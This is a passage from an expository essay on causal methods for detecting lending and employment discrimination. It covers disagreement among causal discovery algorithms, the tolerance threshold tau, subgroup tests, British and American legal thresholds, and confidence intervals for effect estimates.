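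Diagrams from a single algorithm can disagree even more. PC leaves the lines between race and age and between race and sex without arrowheads, so Binkytė and colleagues try each direction that PC allows. They count age and sex as redlining attributes whenever these are mediators. When both are mediators, indirect discrimination against non-white defendants is 0.096. Reversing the arrow between race and age changes this to −0.064, which is discrimination in favour of non-white defendants.

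This range exaggerates the real uncertainty, because race doesn't cause anyone's age. But PC's rules don't allow both arrows to point into race, so race causes age or sex in every diagram it permits, and discarding the absurd diagrams would leave none. The three are probably associated because the file covers only people who were arrested. If arrests depend on race, age and sex, the three will be associated among defendants even if none of them affects the others, but PC can't represent this kind of selection.

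Results for the Adult census data also conflict. Binkytė and colleagues use seven variables and a rough time order, and only SBCN draws an edge from sex to income. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, FCI and GES on the same dataset with more variables, including race and occupation. PC and GES both draw the edge from sex to income. GES finds no directed path from race to income. FCI leaves most of the relationships unresolved, and the only full path it finds from any of the four traits they examine starts from marital status.

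| Direct edge | PC | FCI | GES | SBCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race → reoffending, COMPAS (Binkytė and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sex → income, Adult (Binkytė and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sex → income, Adult (Zanna and colleagues) | Yes | Unresolved | Yes | Not used |

PC gives opposite answers about sex and income in the two studies, and so does GES, so the choice of variables and settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. PC can draw more arrows than FCI only because it assumes there are no hidden common causes, so FCI's unresolved edges don't contradict PC's arrows. That assumption is hard to believe for census data on income, because inherited wealth and unequal access to education affect many of the variables and the file records neither directly.

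Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compare learned diagrams with one they drew up with a medical expert. They study the effect of gender on death in 299 patients with heart failure. The direct effect is −6.88 per cent under the expert's diagram and +3.17 per cent under the one learned by FCI.

The two estimates have opposite signs, but neither is distinguishable from zero. Under the expert's diagram, the standard deviation is above 39 per cent. Estimates this noisy could easily differ in sign even if both diagrams were right.

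The diagrams are better evidence of disagreement. If we ignore the direction of arrows, the expert's diagram has 27 edges. PC and FCI each find the same 7 of them, GES finds 6, and LiNGAM, a method for linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise, finds 10. In FCI's diagram, every mediator becomes a confounder except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, so an investigator would classify the contributions of the others as spurious instead of indirect. The expert's diagram isn't a perfect standard, since it relies on one person and contains cycles, which none of these algorithms allows.

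### Checks before relying on a learned diagram

**Time order** is the easiest check. Binkytė and colleagues sort variables into tiers and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. For the bank, race and age would come first, then address and income, and finally the decision. This ordering rules out mistakes such as Loan → District, but it can't settle the direction of an arrow between two variables in the same tier, such as address and income.

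An investigator should vary the algorithm, the significance level and the list of variables to see how fragile a result is. Agreement between algorithms counts most as evidence when their assumptions differ. PC and FCI begin with similar tests, so an edge that both find has little more support than an edge that only one finds. The evidence is stronger if GES and LD3 also find the edge at several significance levels, although a cause not recorded in the data could still lead to the same error in all four.

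Experts can rule out impossible arrows and identify missing causes. Loan officers know what they consider besides the application form, and applicants may know about practices that aren't recorded in the file. It helps to consult more than one expert and to ask for their diagrams before they see the algorithm's.

A language model can also suggest arrows. In *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, Zanna and Sano (2025) use GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, to judge whether one variable causes another. Their method chooses the next pair to query based on how strongly the variables are statistically associated, the model's confidence, and how often it has already queried that pair. This may work well for general facts, such as whether education affects income. But a language model that has no access to a particular bank's rules can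 only guess whether that bank uses race.

**An experiment** is better than any of these where it is possible. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that ran PC on 100 random half-samples of plant data to find genes that affect flowering time. Biologists could test nine of the new candidates among the 25 highest-ranked genes, and four affected flowering. That success rate is useful when searching more than 21,000 genes, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a bank of discrimination. If a lending program has a field for race, rerunning the same applications with only that field changed tests the direct edge without a learned diagram.

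**Reporting every diagram that has not been ruled out** keeps an investigator from choosing the most convenient one. For each diagram, the investigator should report whether it contains the direct edge and give the estimated effects, as Binkytė and colleagues do when they publish a range over all the allowed directions. Zanna and colleagues propose a form for this called a Causal Card. It records the claim, the diagrams considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how far the finding depends on them, and what the institution decided to do. It also labels each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

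A negative result needs careful wording. Another analyst can check the statement "PC found no edge from race to the decision among these seven variables at the 0.01 level", but it does not imply the much stronger claim that the bank does not use race.

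## How a tolerance changes the criteria

Even a correct diagram doesn't show how large an arrow's effect is. A bank that lowers every Black applicant's chance of a loan by a tenth of a percentage point has the same diagram as a bank that lowers it by 30 points. To distinguish such banks, Zhang, Wu and Wu claim discrimination only when an effect is larger than a threshold, tau.

### The rule

The rule considers each group in turn. For Black applicants, the direct effect is the amount by which their approval rate would rise if the bank took them for white. Without confounders, it equals:

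Σ P(q | x1) × [P(y | x0, q) − P(y | x1, q)]

q stands for a combination of values of the other variables that directly affect the decision, such as district and income. Swapping x0 and x1 gives the direct effect for white applicants. Zhang, Wu and Wu conclude that there is direct discrimination if either group's direct effect is greater than tau. They conclude that there is indirect discrimination if either group would gain more than tau from having the other group's values along the redlining paths. Because the rule applies to both groups, it also covers discrimination against white applicants. The user chooses tau, which must be greater than zero, and the experiments use 0.05.

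In the journal version, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu write that discrimination "exists" above tau, where the conference version has "is claimed". The conference wording seems better, because whether a bank discriminates shouldn't depend on a number the investigator picked.

A value of tau means little without the calculation that goes with it. Take the earlier bank that approves half of all applicants, but only 30 per cent of Black applicants from certain districts. The sizes of the effects, and the verdicts at 0.05, depend on the measure:

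| Calculation | Direct | Indirect | Claims at tau = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific effects for Black applicants | 0.10 | 0.06 | Both |
| Explanation formula, starting from Black applicants | 0.10 | 0 | Direct only |
| Explanation formula, starting from white applicants | 0.04 | 0.06 | Indirect only |

The path-specific effects in the first row add up to 0.16, more than the whole gap of 0.10, because the penalty depends on race and district together and so counts towards both effects. According to the journal version, the effects add up to the whole gap if every function in the model is linear and the redlining paths include every indirect path.

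### Tau and Zhang and Bareinboim's criteria

Zhang and Bareinboim's criteria for direct and indirect discrimination have no tau. The closest thing to a version with tau is in *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), whose second author, Xintao Wu, was one of the three people who introduced tau. Carey and Wu give each causal measure of fairness a strict version, which allows no effect, and a relaxed version, which often compares the effect with tau. They include Ctf-DE and Ctf-IE, which they credit to Zhang and Bareinboim, but not Ctf-SE.

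This puts the tolerance on the size of an effect and leaves the criterion about the diagram as it was, since an arrow is either there or not. The result is three different standards for direct discrimination:

1. The diagram has no direct edge.
2. The direct effect is zero.
3. The direct effect is no greater than tau.

A bank that meets one standard also meets those below it, but not necessarily those above it. The verdicts differ as follows:

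| Situation | Verdict from the edge alone | Verdict with tau |
|---|---|---|
| No edge | No discrimination | No claim |
| Edge, but opposite influences cancel | Discrimination | No claim |
| Edge, effect no greater than tau | Discrimination | No claim |
| Edge, effect greater than tau | Discrimination | Claim |

The edge is therefore necessary for a claim but no longer sufficient. If the rest of the model is correct, an effect above tau still proves that the edge exists, because the effect is non-zero. When the effect is below tau, the edge may still exist and the bank may still treat some subgroups unfairly.

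A tolerance also makes it easier for opposite influences to go undetected, because they no longer have to cancel exactly. The start-up with opposite 20-point preferences among younger and older applicants has a natural direct effect of zero only if the two age groups are equal in size. With tau at 0.05, the start-up passes if older applicants make up between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the total.

On the other hand, a tolerance can settle some cases that a test for exactly zero cannot. When a recanting witness makes an indirect effect impossible to calculate, the journal version of Zhang, Wu and Wu's work calculates lower and upper bounds on it. If the upper bounds for both groups are no greater than tau, the algorithm reports no indirect discrimination. If either lower bound is greater than tau, it reports discrimination. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". The tolerance helps because a range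 of possible values can show that an effect is small, though not that it is exactly zero.

These bounds can be too wide to help. In the earlier pair of lending models that no data can distinguish, the effect through postal code is one third in one model and one sixth in the other, both far above 0.05. But the journal version's formula gives a range from zero to one third, so the algorithm would still return "unknown".

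### Whether faithfulness still matters

An investigator who knows the diagram doesn't need to assume faithfulness to reach a verdict. The verdict concerns only the size of an average effect, which is small when opposite influences cancel, and not whether the arrow exists.

Faithfulness becomes necessary again if an algorithm learns the diagram. Zhang, Wu and Wu run PC and then calculate the effects from the diagram it returns. If PC has deleted the edge between race and the loan, approval can't depend on race in that diagram once q is fixed. The two approval rates in the formula's square brackets are then equal, so the calculated direct effect is exactly zero and can't exceed tau, however small tau is.

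One bank gives Black applicants a bonus of 0.06 to offset the effect of its districts. With the correct diagram and tau at 0.05, the rule yields findings of direct discrimination against white applicants and indirect discrimination against Black applicants, each with an effect of 0.06. But PC wrongly deletes the direct edge from Race to Loan. If the known time order then orients the remaining edges as Race → District → Loan, the calculated direct effect is zero, and the indirect effect is about 0.054 if the two groups are the same size. Since 0.054 is still above tau, the rule yields only the finding of indirect discrimination.

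An extra arrow does less harm than a missing one. If PC keeps a direct edge that doesn't exist, and the data include the other causes of the decision, the estimated effect will usually be close to zero and therefore below tau. It therefore makes sense to draw the direct edge whatever PC finds, and then estimate its effect. This precaution is harder to extend to indirect paths, because one missing arrow anywhere in a chain sets the effect along that chain to zero.

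### The loan example at three thresholds

In the worked loan example, all three effects are to the disadvantage of Black applicants. The column headings give their sizes:

| Tau | Direct (0.04) | Indirect (0.06) | Spurious (0.04) | Total gap (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| 0.05 | Below | Above | Below | Above |
| 0.07 | Below | Below | Below | Above |

Zhang, Wu and Wu would use only the direct and indirect columns, even in the journal version, which can adjust for a confounder such as age.

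With a tolerance of 0.05, the bank passes the test for direct discrimination even though its rule subtracts 0.04 for being Black. This is hard to reconcile with disparate treatment doctrine, where the question is whether the bank used race, not how much difference it made. A tolerance for direct discrimination is easier to defend when the investigator has only an estimate and can't tell a small effect from an error in the data. An investigator who can read the rule doesn't need to infer the edge from the size of its effect.

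### Small effects that add up

With tau at 0.07, the bank passes all three separate tests, although Black applicants' approval rate is 14 points lower. Plečko and Bareinboim call an outcome totally fair when it is free of direct, indirect and spurious effects. Without a tolerance, all three effects must be zero to pass, so there can be no gap. With a tolerance, the three effects can add up to three times tau, so separate limits of 0.05 allow a gap of up to 15 points.

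A limit on the total gap would catch this bank, but it would also count differences that a bank can justify, such as those due to income. It would miss the bank with the offsetting bonus, because that bank's total gap is zero.

A better addition would be a limit on the joint effect, the change in approvals when race changes along all the discriminatory paths at once. In the loan example, the direct edge and the path through district have a joint effect of 0.10, which is above all three values of tau. Zhang, Wu and Wu's rule doesn't compare this joint effect with tau.

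The joint effect can reveal discrimination that the separate tests miss almost completely. Suppose a bank adds 0.2 to the approval probability of white applicants from certain favoured districts, where half of white applicants and 2 per cent of Black applicants live. Everyone else has the same probability of approval, so the gap is 0.10. The rule would evaluate the bank as follows:

- If the bank took Black applicants for white, their approval rate would rise by only 0.004, because few of them live in the favoured districts.
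- If Black applicants had white applicants' districts, their approval rate would not rise at all, because the bonus is only for white people.
- White applicants would lose from either change, and the rule counts only gains.

The rule therefore yields no conclusion, even when tau is 0.005. If race and district changed together, Black applicants would gain the full 10 points.

An investigator can also bring an effect below tau by splitting it into parts. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* gives formulas that split an indirect effect among several mediators. If half of the bank's indirect effect of 0.06 came from local crime figures and half from local house prices, each half would be 0.03 and would pass at a tau of 0.05. The size of each part can also depend on the order in which the mediators enter the calculation. The paper proves that the order makes no difference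 in a linear model whose mediators are independent given the protected attribute and the confounders, but this is not guaranteed in other models. Zhang, Wu and Wu's rule avoids the problem by measuring all the redlining paths together.

Their rule doesn't prevent effects from moving between the direct and indirect categories. Suppose the investigator adds applicants' names to the diagram and finds that half of the direct effect of 0.04 runs through them. If names count as a redlining attribute, the direct effect falls to 0.02 and the indirect effect rises from 0.06 to 0.08, although the bank has not changed its behaviour and the joint effect is still 0.10. The investigator can then no longer claim direct discrimination at a tau of 0.03, but can now claim indirect discrimination at a tau of 0.07.

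The same difficulty arises with more than one protected attribute. The journal version suggests testing either each attribute separately or every combination, and leaves the comparison for future work. If a bank deducts 0.04 for being Black and another 0.04 for being a woman, it passes both separate tests at a threshold of 0.05. But Black women lose 0.08 compared with white men, so the bank fails the combined test. The combined test seems preferable, though it requires enough data on each combination.

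### Subgroups that an average hides

Some discrimination passes at any tau. The two loan officers with opposite prejudices, for example, produce an average direct effect of zero. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) gives a stricter test, for direct discrimination only. It compares the two groups within every combination of the decision's other direct causes, and the data pass only if every difference is smaller than tau. This test can detect opposite effects if the file records what distinguishes the cases.

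They illustrate it with an invented university where admission depends on gender, department and test score:

| Department and score | Women admitted | Men admitted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Computer science, high | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Electrical engineering, low | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| Electrical engineering, high | 60% | 50% | −10 |

The university admits about 43 per cent of both women and men overall, and the rates are also equal within each department. The path-specific formula gives a direct effect of about −0.002 for women and 0.002 for men, so the university would pass the average test at almost any tau. The subgroup test flags all four rows at a tau of 0.05, including the row where the difference is exactly five points. Zhang, Wu and Wu suggest that such a university might be rejecting strong male applicants on purpose, to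 rebut a claim that it discriminates against women.

Checking the finest groups is enough because every coarser comparison that correctly measures the direct effect is provably a weighted average of the differences in these groups. If all the differences are smaller than tau, their weighted averages must be too. The path-specific direct effect is also such an average, so data that pass the subgroup test always pass the average test, but data can pass the average test and still fail the subgroup test.

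Other subgroup-level definitions allow no tolerance. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022), an unfair influence of the protected attribute counts as direct discrimination if its controlled direct effect is non-zero for even one combination of the other inputs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Zhang and Bareinboim for the idea that any non-zero unmediated influence is direct discrimination, and applies it to AI agents using a gap in expected utility. An agent "intends" to avoid direct discrimination only if this gap is zero in every context and for every decision.

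The definitions therefore differ in two independent ways:

| | No tolerance | With tau |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Carey and Wu, strict version | Zhang, Wu and Wu, path-specific rule |
| Every subgroup | *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*; *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* | Zhang, Wu and Wu, subgroup rule |

Averaging over several racial groups can hide effects in the same way. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* compares two racial groups with three others in the Adult census data. The direct effects on income range from −0.126 to 0.030 across the six pairs. Their average is −0.024, or −0.011 when larger groups get more weight. With tau at 0.05, both averages pass, although two of the six effects exceed tau in absolute value. The journal version of Zhang, Wu and Wu's work avoids this by testing each pair separately.

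### The Adult and Dutch census data

Zhang, Wu and Wu apply the path-specific rule to two census datasets, with sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the redlining attribute. The outcome is high income in the Adult data and a high-income occupation in the Dutch census of 2001. They learn both diagrams with PC and a rough time order, and set tau to 0.05:

| Dataset | Direct effect | Claim | Indirect effect | Claim |
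|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | No | 0.175 | Yes |
| Dutch census | 0.220 | Yes | 0.001 | No |

Any tau from 0.025 to just under 0.175 gives the same four verdicts, so its exact value hardly matters here. But neither outcome is a decision that a particular person or institution made, so it isn't clear who would be discriminating.

The subgroup test supports the finding of direct discrimination in the Dutch data. Zhang, Wu and Wu divide people into 12 groups by education and age, and men are ahead in every group, by 6.2 to 43.5 points. The grouping doesn't account for other possible causes of occupation, such as field of study, so some of the difference may not be direct.

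For the Adult data, the two tests disagree. The subgroup test compares men and women in 376 groups, and the differences range from −0.85 to 0.67. Men are ahead by more than five points in 90 groups, and women in 49. The mean difference is only 0.004, even though there are large differences in both directions. Some of the large differences are probably noise, since a group with only a few people can easily show an extreme difference.

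### Three diagrams of the same data

The 2026 paper on automatic fairness analysis also studies sex and income in the Adult data, using two diagrams. The first has education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, and gives the direct effect of about 16 points mentioned earlier. The second has relationship (a person's position in the household, such as husband or wife) and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. It gives a direct effect of −0.005, slightly in women's favour.

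| Diagram | Role of family position | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu | Marital status is a mediator | 0.025 | 0.175 | Not measured |
| *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, education model | Not included | About 0.16 | Small | Small |
| *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, relationship model | Relationship is a confounder | −0.005 | 0.010 | 0.168 |

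The 2026 paper measures the probability of low income, whereas Zhang, Wu and Wu measure the probability of high income. With only two income categories, this difference changes the sign of an effect but not its size, so it doesn't explain the disagreement.

Family position is a more likely explanation. In each analysis, one effect accounts for 16 to 18 points. Zhang, Wu and Wu attribute it to indirect discrimination through marital status, while in the relationship model it comes from a confounder. The education model contains neither variable, so its direct effect probably includes most of their influence.

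All three diagrams are open to objection. In the education model, education is a confounder, even though a person's sex can affect their education and not the reverse. In Zhang, Wu and Wu's diagram, every path through marital status counts as discriminatory. If marriage affects working hours, that includes the path from marriage through hours to income, even though their journal version gives working hours as an example of an explainable difference.

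The relationship model is the least convincing. Sex affects whether a spouse is a husband or a wife, so relationship can't be a confounder that sex doesn't affect. The data also contain almost no female husbands or male wives to compare with the others. The software adds an imaginary record for each possible outcome, so where there are no real records, it gives high and low income equal probability. The direct effect of almost zero therefore depends partly on these imaginary records. They may also explain why the total gap is 17 points in this model and 19 in the education model, since the total gap doesn't depend on the diagram.

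For the Adult data, the choice of diagram matters more than the choice of tau. With tau at 0.05, only the education model leads to a claim of direct discrimination. The three diagrams lead to different conclusions at every tau below about 0.16, and a threshold that high would allow most of the observed gap. Tau matters more when effects are close to it, as in the loan example.

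## Choosing tau and applying it to uncertain estimates

In the loan example, the direct effect is 0.04 and the effect through district is 0.06, so the verdicts depend on whether tau is 0.03, 0.05 or 0.07. Zhang, Wu and Wu leave the choice to the user and the law. As a precedent, they write in both the journal version and *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* that Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation sets tau at 0.05, "namely a 5% difference". The part of that law that defines discrimination contains no such figure.

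### The search for the five per cent

Part I of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* defines direct discrimination as treating a woman less favourably than a man "on the grounds of her sex". Indirect discrimination occurs when someone, such as an employer, applies the same requirement to both sexes and three things are true:

- The proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men.
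- The employer cannot justify the requirement on grounds other than sex.
- The requirement harms a woman because she cannot comply with it.

Neither definition gives a percentage, and the words "considerably smaller" apply only to indirect discrimination. Zhang, Wu and Wu cite no source for their claim. The journal version cites *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) for the measure itself, which is the difference between two groups' rates. The survey notes that UK legislation mentions such a difference, but its discussion of legal thresholds gives figures only for the United States, not for Britain.

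The 0.05 may come from a later court case, though this is a guess. In 1998, the Court of Appeal considered a new London Underground roster that made it hard for Susan Edwards, who had sole care of a child, to go on working as a train operator. All 2,023 male operators and 20 of the 21 women (95.2 per cent) could comply with the roster. The court upheld a finding of indirect discrimination, as The Independent's *New roster created discrimination on sex ground* (1998) reported. The gap was 4.8 percentage points, so the roster would not have counted as discriminatory under a tau of 0.05.

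A larger gap was harder to judge two years later, in the House of Lords case *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000). From 1985, employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. That year, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women qualified, a gap of 8.5 points. The European Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap could still be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time.

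The gap stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 points until 1991. Lord Nicholls placed the figures "in borderline country" but found them sufficient, and two of the other four judges agreed. The claimants still lost because the same three judges accepted the government's argument that the rule would encourage employers to hire.

No single value of tau fits both cases. Any threshold low enough to flag the 4.8-point gap at London Underground would also have flagged the 8.5-point gap from 1985, which was not enough by itself. The courts were also comparing how many men and women could comply with a rule, which is different from measuring an effect along a path in a causal diagram.

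In the unfair dismissal case before the European Court, the claimants proposed that anything more than a minimal difference should count, which amounts to a very small tau. The UK government wanted to require a "markedly different impact", which amounts to a large tau. The European Commission proposed statistical significance, which concerns the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gap. The court kept to "considerably smaller" and did not set a number.

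The Equality Act 2010, which replaced the 1975 Act in Great Britain, doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Section 19, quoted in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Others v Home Office*, covers neutral rules that put people who share a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage". Such a rule is lawful if the person applying it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 13 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and it sets no minimum difference in treatment.

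### Differences and ratios

American law does have a well-known number, but it limits a ratio. Under the four-fifths guideline, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978, there is initial evidence of adverse impact if the protected group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the other group's. Applied to loans, this can give a different verdict from a limit of five points on the difference:

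| White approval rate | Black approval rate | Difference in points | Ratio | Five-point limit | Four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 5 | 0.17 | Pass | Fail |
| 25% | 20% | 5 | 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| 58% | 44% | 14 | 0.76 | Fail | Fail |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.89 | Fail | Pass |

The four-fifths guideline allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, which equals five percentage points when the higher rate is 25 per cent. The guideline is stricter than the five-point limit when the higher rate is below 25 per cent, and more lenient when it is above. For a scarce benefit, the difference in rates can be badly misleading. In the first row, white applicants are six times as likely to get a loan, yet the bank is still within the five-point limit.

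The weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether one counts successes or failures, whereas a difference has the same size either way. In the first row, 94 per cent of white and 99 per cent of Black applicants are refused, a ratio of 0.95. In the unfair dismissal case, women were 89 per cent as likely as men to qualify in 1985, but about 1.4 times as likely not to qualify. According to the transcript of the Court of Appeal's *London Underground Ltd v Edwards* (1998), London Underground's lawyer, when asking for permission to appeal against the ruling on its roster, pointed out that Lord Justice Simon Brown had noted the lack of any authority directly on the Act's focus on those who can comply.

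Researchers can also write the effects along separate paths as ratios. In *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) define direct, indirect and spurious effects that multiply to give the total. In the worked loan example, the four approval rates give ratios of 0.44/0.48 = 0.92 for the direct effect, 0.48/0.54 = 0.89 for the indirect effect and 0.54/0.58 = 0.93 for the spurious effect. Each is well above 0.8, but their product is 0.76. A four-fifths limit on each path would therefore pass a bank that fails the guideline overall, just as separate limits on differences can.

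Romei and Ruggieri describe the guideline as it stood in 2013. The guideline concerns selection for jobs, not lending, and an employer can rebut the evidence by justifying the selection method. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, which covers this kind of claim. Anyone who plans to rely on the guideline should first confirm that it is still in force.

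### Whether to tolerate any effect

The law doesn't specify tau, so the choice needs another justification. Shingaki and Kuroki consider a complete absence of discrimination too strict a standard in practice. Three reasons could support a tolerance, some better than others.

Measurement error is the most common reason for setting tau above zero, since an estimate is almost never exactly zero even if the bank ignores race. This error calls for care with estimates, but it doesn't justify accepting a real effect. A tau meant only to absorb chance variation should shrink as the number of records grows. An investigator can instead report an interval to deal with chance, and keep tau for effects that would be acceptable even if everyone knew their exact size. Errors from omitted variables or misrecorded data don't shrink with more records, so they leave some case for a margin.

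Cost is a better reason for tolerating indirect effects than direct ones. A bank that stops using postal codes may lose information about who will repay. If it finds that race itself predicts repayment, ignoring race may also cost it money, but the ban on direct discrimination forbids it from using race to avoid that cost.

The remaining reason is that some effects are too small to matter, though this depends on how many people they affect and how often. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a loan is hardly noticeable to one applicant, but for a bank with 100,000 Black applicants a year it means about 100 fewer loans. An effect of 0.05 means 5,000 fewer. Small effects also build up when people face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If men have a 50 per cent chance at each of five promotions and women have a 45 per cent chance, 3.1 per cent of the men and 1.8 per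 cent of the women get all five.

The main moral objection to a tolerance is that direct discrimination wrongs each person who receives worse treatment. The 1975 definition reflects this, since it concerns how someone treats "a woman" rather than how women fare on average. If the direct effect on 1,000 Black applicants is −0.04, about 40 fewer of them get loans, and more than 40 lost out if the bank's use of race also helped some Black applicants. An average effect under five points does not justify denying those people loans because of their race.

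A regulator with few investigators may reasonably pursue the largest effects first, and a court may award less compensation for a smaller loss. Both can do this and still count the small effect as discrimination. For direct effects, a tolerance therefore makes more sense as a way to choose cases than as part of the definition of discrimination.

This suggests a tau of zero for direct effects and a positive tau for indirect effects, which is roughly how British law works. Neither Act sets a threshold for direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, Lord Nicholls explained that employers' requirements need not have "precisely the same impact" on men and women, but employers must avoid unjustifiable requirements whose impact differs considerably.

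But the match is not exact. The law allows some direct discrimination, such as hiring only men to play a male character in a film, and the 2010 Act lets employers justify direct discrimination by age. For indirect discrimination, Zhang, Wu and Wu decide which variables are unjustified before they measure anything, whereas the British courts first look for a disparity and then consider whether the employer can justify it.

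With a zero tolerance, an investigator could use statistics to show that a bank discriminated directly, but never to show that it didn't, because no finite set of records can prove that an effect is exactly zero. To rule out direct discrimination, the investigator would have to read the decision rule, or rerun the decision program on the same applications with only the race field changed.

### Judging an uncertain estimate

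With a positive tau, statistics can support either verdict. Suppose a tester sends a bank equivalent applications and assigns the stated race at random, so that the difference in approval rates estimates the direct effect. Romei and Ruggieri give the standard margin of error for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of size n₁ and n₂. At the 95 per cent level it is:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

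The interval runs from the observed difference minus this margin to the observed difference plus it. With the effect measured as the white approval rate minus the Black one, the tester can judge the bank as follows:

- If the whole interval is above tau, claim discrimination against Black applicants.
- If the whole interval is below −tau, claim discrimination against white applicants.
- If the whole interval is between −tau and tau, clear the bank.
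- Otherwise, leave the verdict open.

Here are the results for a white approval rate of 50 per cent and a tau of 0.05:

| Applications per race | Observed difference | 95% interval | Rules out zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | −0.088 to 0.108 | No | Open |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | −0.021 to 0.041 | No | Clear |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.016 | Yes | Clear |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.029 to 0.091 | Yes | Open |
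| 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.054 to 0.066 | Yes | Claim |

Neither of the first two rows shows a statistically significant difference, but the result from 200 applications per race is compatible with an effect of 0.10, twice the tolerance. If the true effect were 0.08, a test of that size would still fail to rule out zero about 64 per cent of the time. Treating such a failure as proof of a small effect would give banks a reason to keep few records.

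The third row shows the opposite mistake. With 50,000 applications per race, the tester can be equally confident that the effect is not zero and that it is below tau. A significant result is evidence that an effect exists, but the effect may still be tiny.

Some legal thresholds conflate these two questions. Romei and Ruggieri trace one such rule to a 1977 American case on jury selection. It requires the number of people selected from a protected group to be no more than three standard deviations below the number expected under random selection. If the group makes up half the population, it needs at least 35 of 100 places, but at least 4,850 of 10,000. A 40 per cent share would therefore pass with 100 places but fail with 10,000.

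With a 95 per cent interval, a bank whose true effect exactly equals tau would face a false claim that its effect exceeds tau about 2.5 per cent of the time. A bank just over the threshold would be wrongly cleared no more often than that. Trying to show that an effect is small is called equivalence testing.

The formula is unreliable when the counts are very low, as at London Underground, where one woman out of 21 could not comply. A more exact method gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.1 to 24 per cent for the proportion of women who would have difficulty with such a roster. With tau set at 0.05, the data would not settle whether the effect exceeds the threshold. The Court of Appeal considered the small numbers but drew a different conclusion. Lord Justice Potter observed that one more woman unable to comply would have raised the figure to about 10 per cent, while one man unable to comply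 would hardly have changed the comparison. The tribunal was also judging the effect on the existing workforce, for which it had complete figures.

An open verdict helps the side that doesn't have to prove its case. In a lawsuit, the claimant usually needs evidence of a disparity before the employer or lender has to justify anything, so an open verdict helps the defendant. If a regulator requires a lender to show that a new program doesn't discriminate before using it, the regulator could refuse permission on the same evidence.

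Zhang, Wu and Wu's algorithm does not account for sampling error, since it compares the estimate itself with tau. If tau is 0.05, the algorithm reports discrimination for an estimate of 0.051 but not for one of 0.049, whether the estimates come from 200 records or 200,000.

### Bounds that more data cannot narrow

Their algorithm can also return "unknown" when a recanting witness leaves only upper and lower bounds on an indirect effect. In the earlier loan example, where income was the witness, the bounds were zero and one third. The journal version computes the upper bound by assuming the district that is best for approval at each applicant's actual income, and the lower bound by assuming the worst district.

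The bank in that example approves two thirds of Black applicants. It would approve all of them if they lived in good districts, which gives the upper bound. Those on low incomes already live in bad districts, so the worst case leaves the approval rate at two thirds, which gives the lower bound.

Zhang, Wu and Wu also calculate bounds for the Adult census data. In place of marital status, they try five other variables as the redlining attribute, each of which creates a recanting witness. The figures are for the gain in women's probability of a high income:

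| Redlining attribute | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at tau = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.114 | 0.361 | Open |
| Working hours | −0.027 | 0.072 | Open |
| Occupation | −0.069 | 0.039 | Clear |
| Relationship | −0.086 | 0.015 | Clear |
| Type of employer | −0.014 | 0.016 | Clear |

These bounds can't support a claim of indirect discrimination against women at any tau, because every lower bound is negative. If tau were raised to 0.075, the bounds would rule out indirect discrimination through working hours, and if it were lowered to 0.03, they would no longer rule it out through occupation.

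The three "clear" verdicts should be read with some caution. The algorithm is supposed to check the possible gain for men too, but the published results cover only women. The algorithm also treats the bounds as exact, although they are estimated from a sample. A more careful investigator would add a margin of error outside each bound before comparing it with tau. More records would shrink that margin but would not close the gap between the bounds, because the gap comes from information that records cannot contain.

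### Intervals for Zhang and Bareinboim's measures

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a 2025 paper by Saeyoung Rho, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, combines both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. Its method, which allows for hidden common causes, first uses FCI and background knowledge to choose a diagram. It then generates thousands of complete causal models that fit the diagram and the data. Each model gives a value for the effect, and the middle 95 per cent of these values form the interval.

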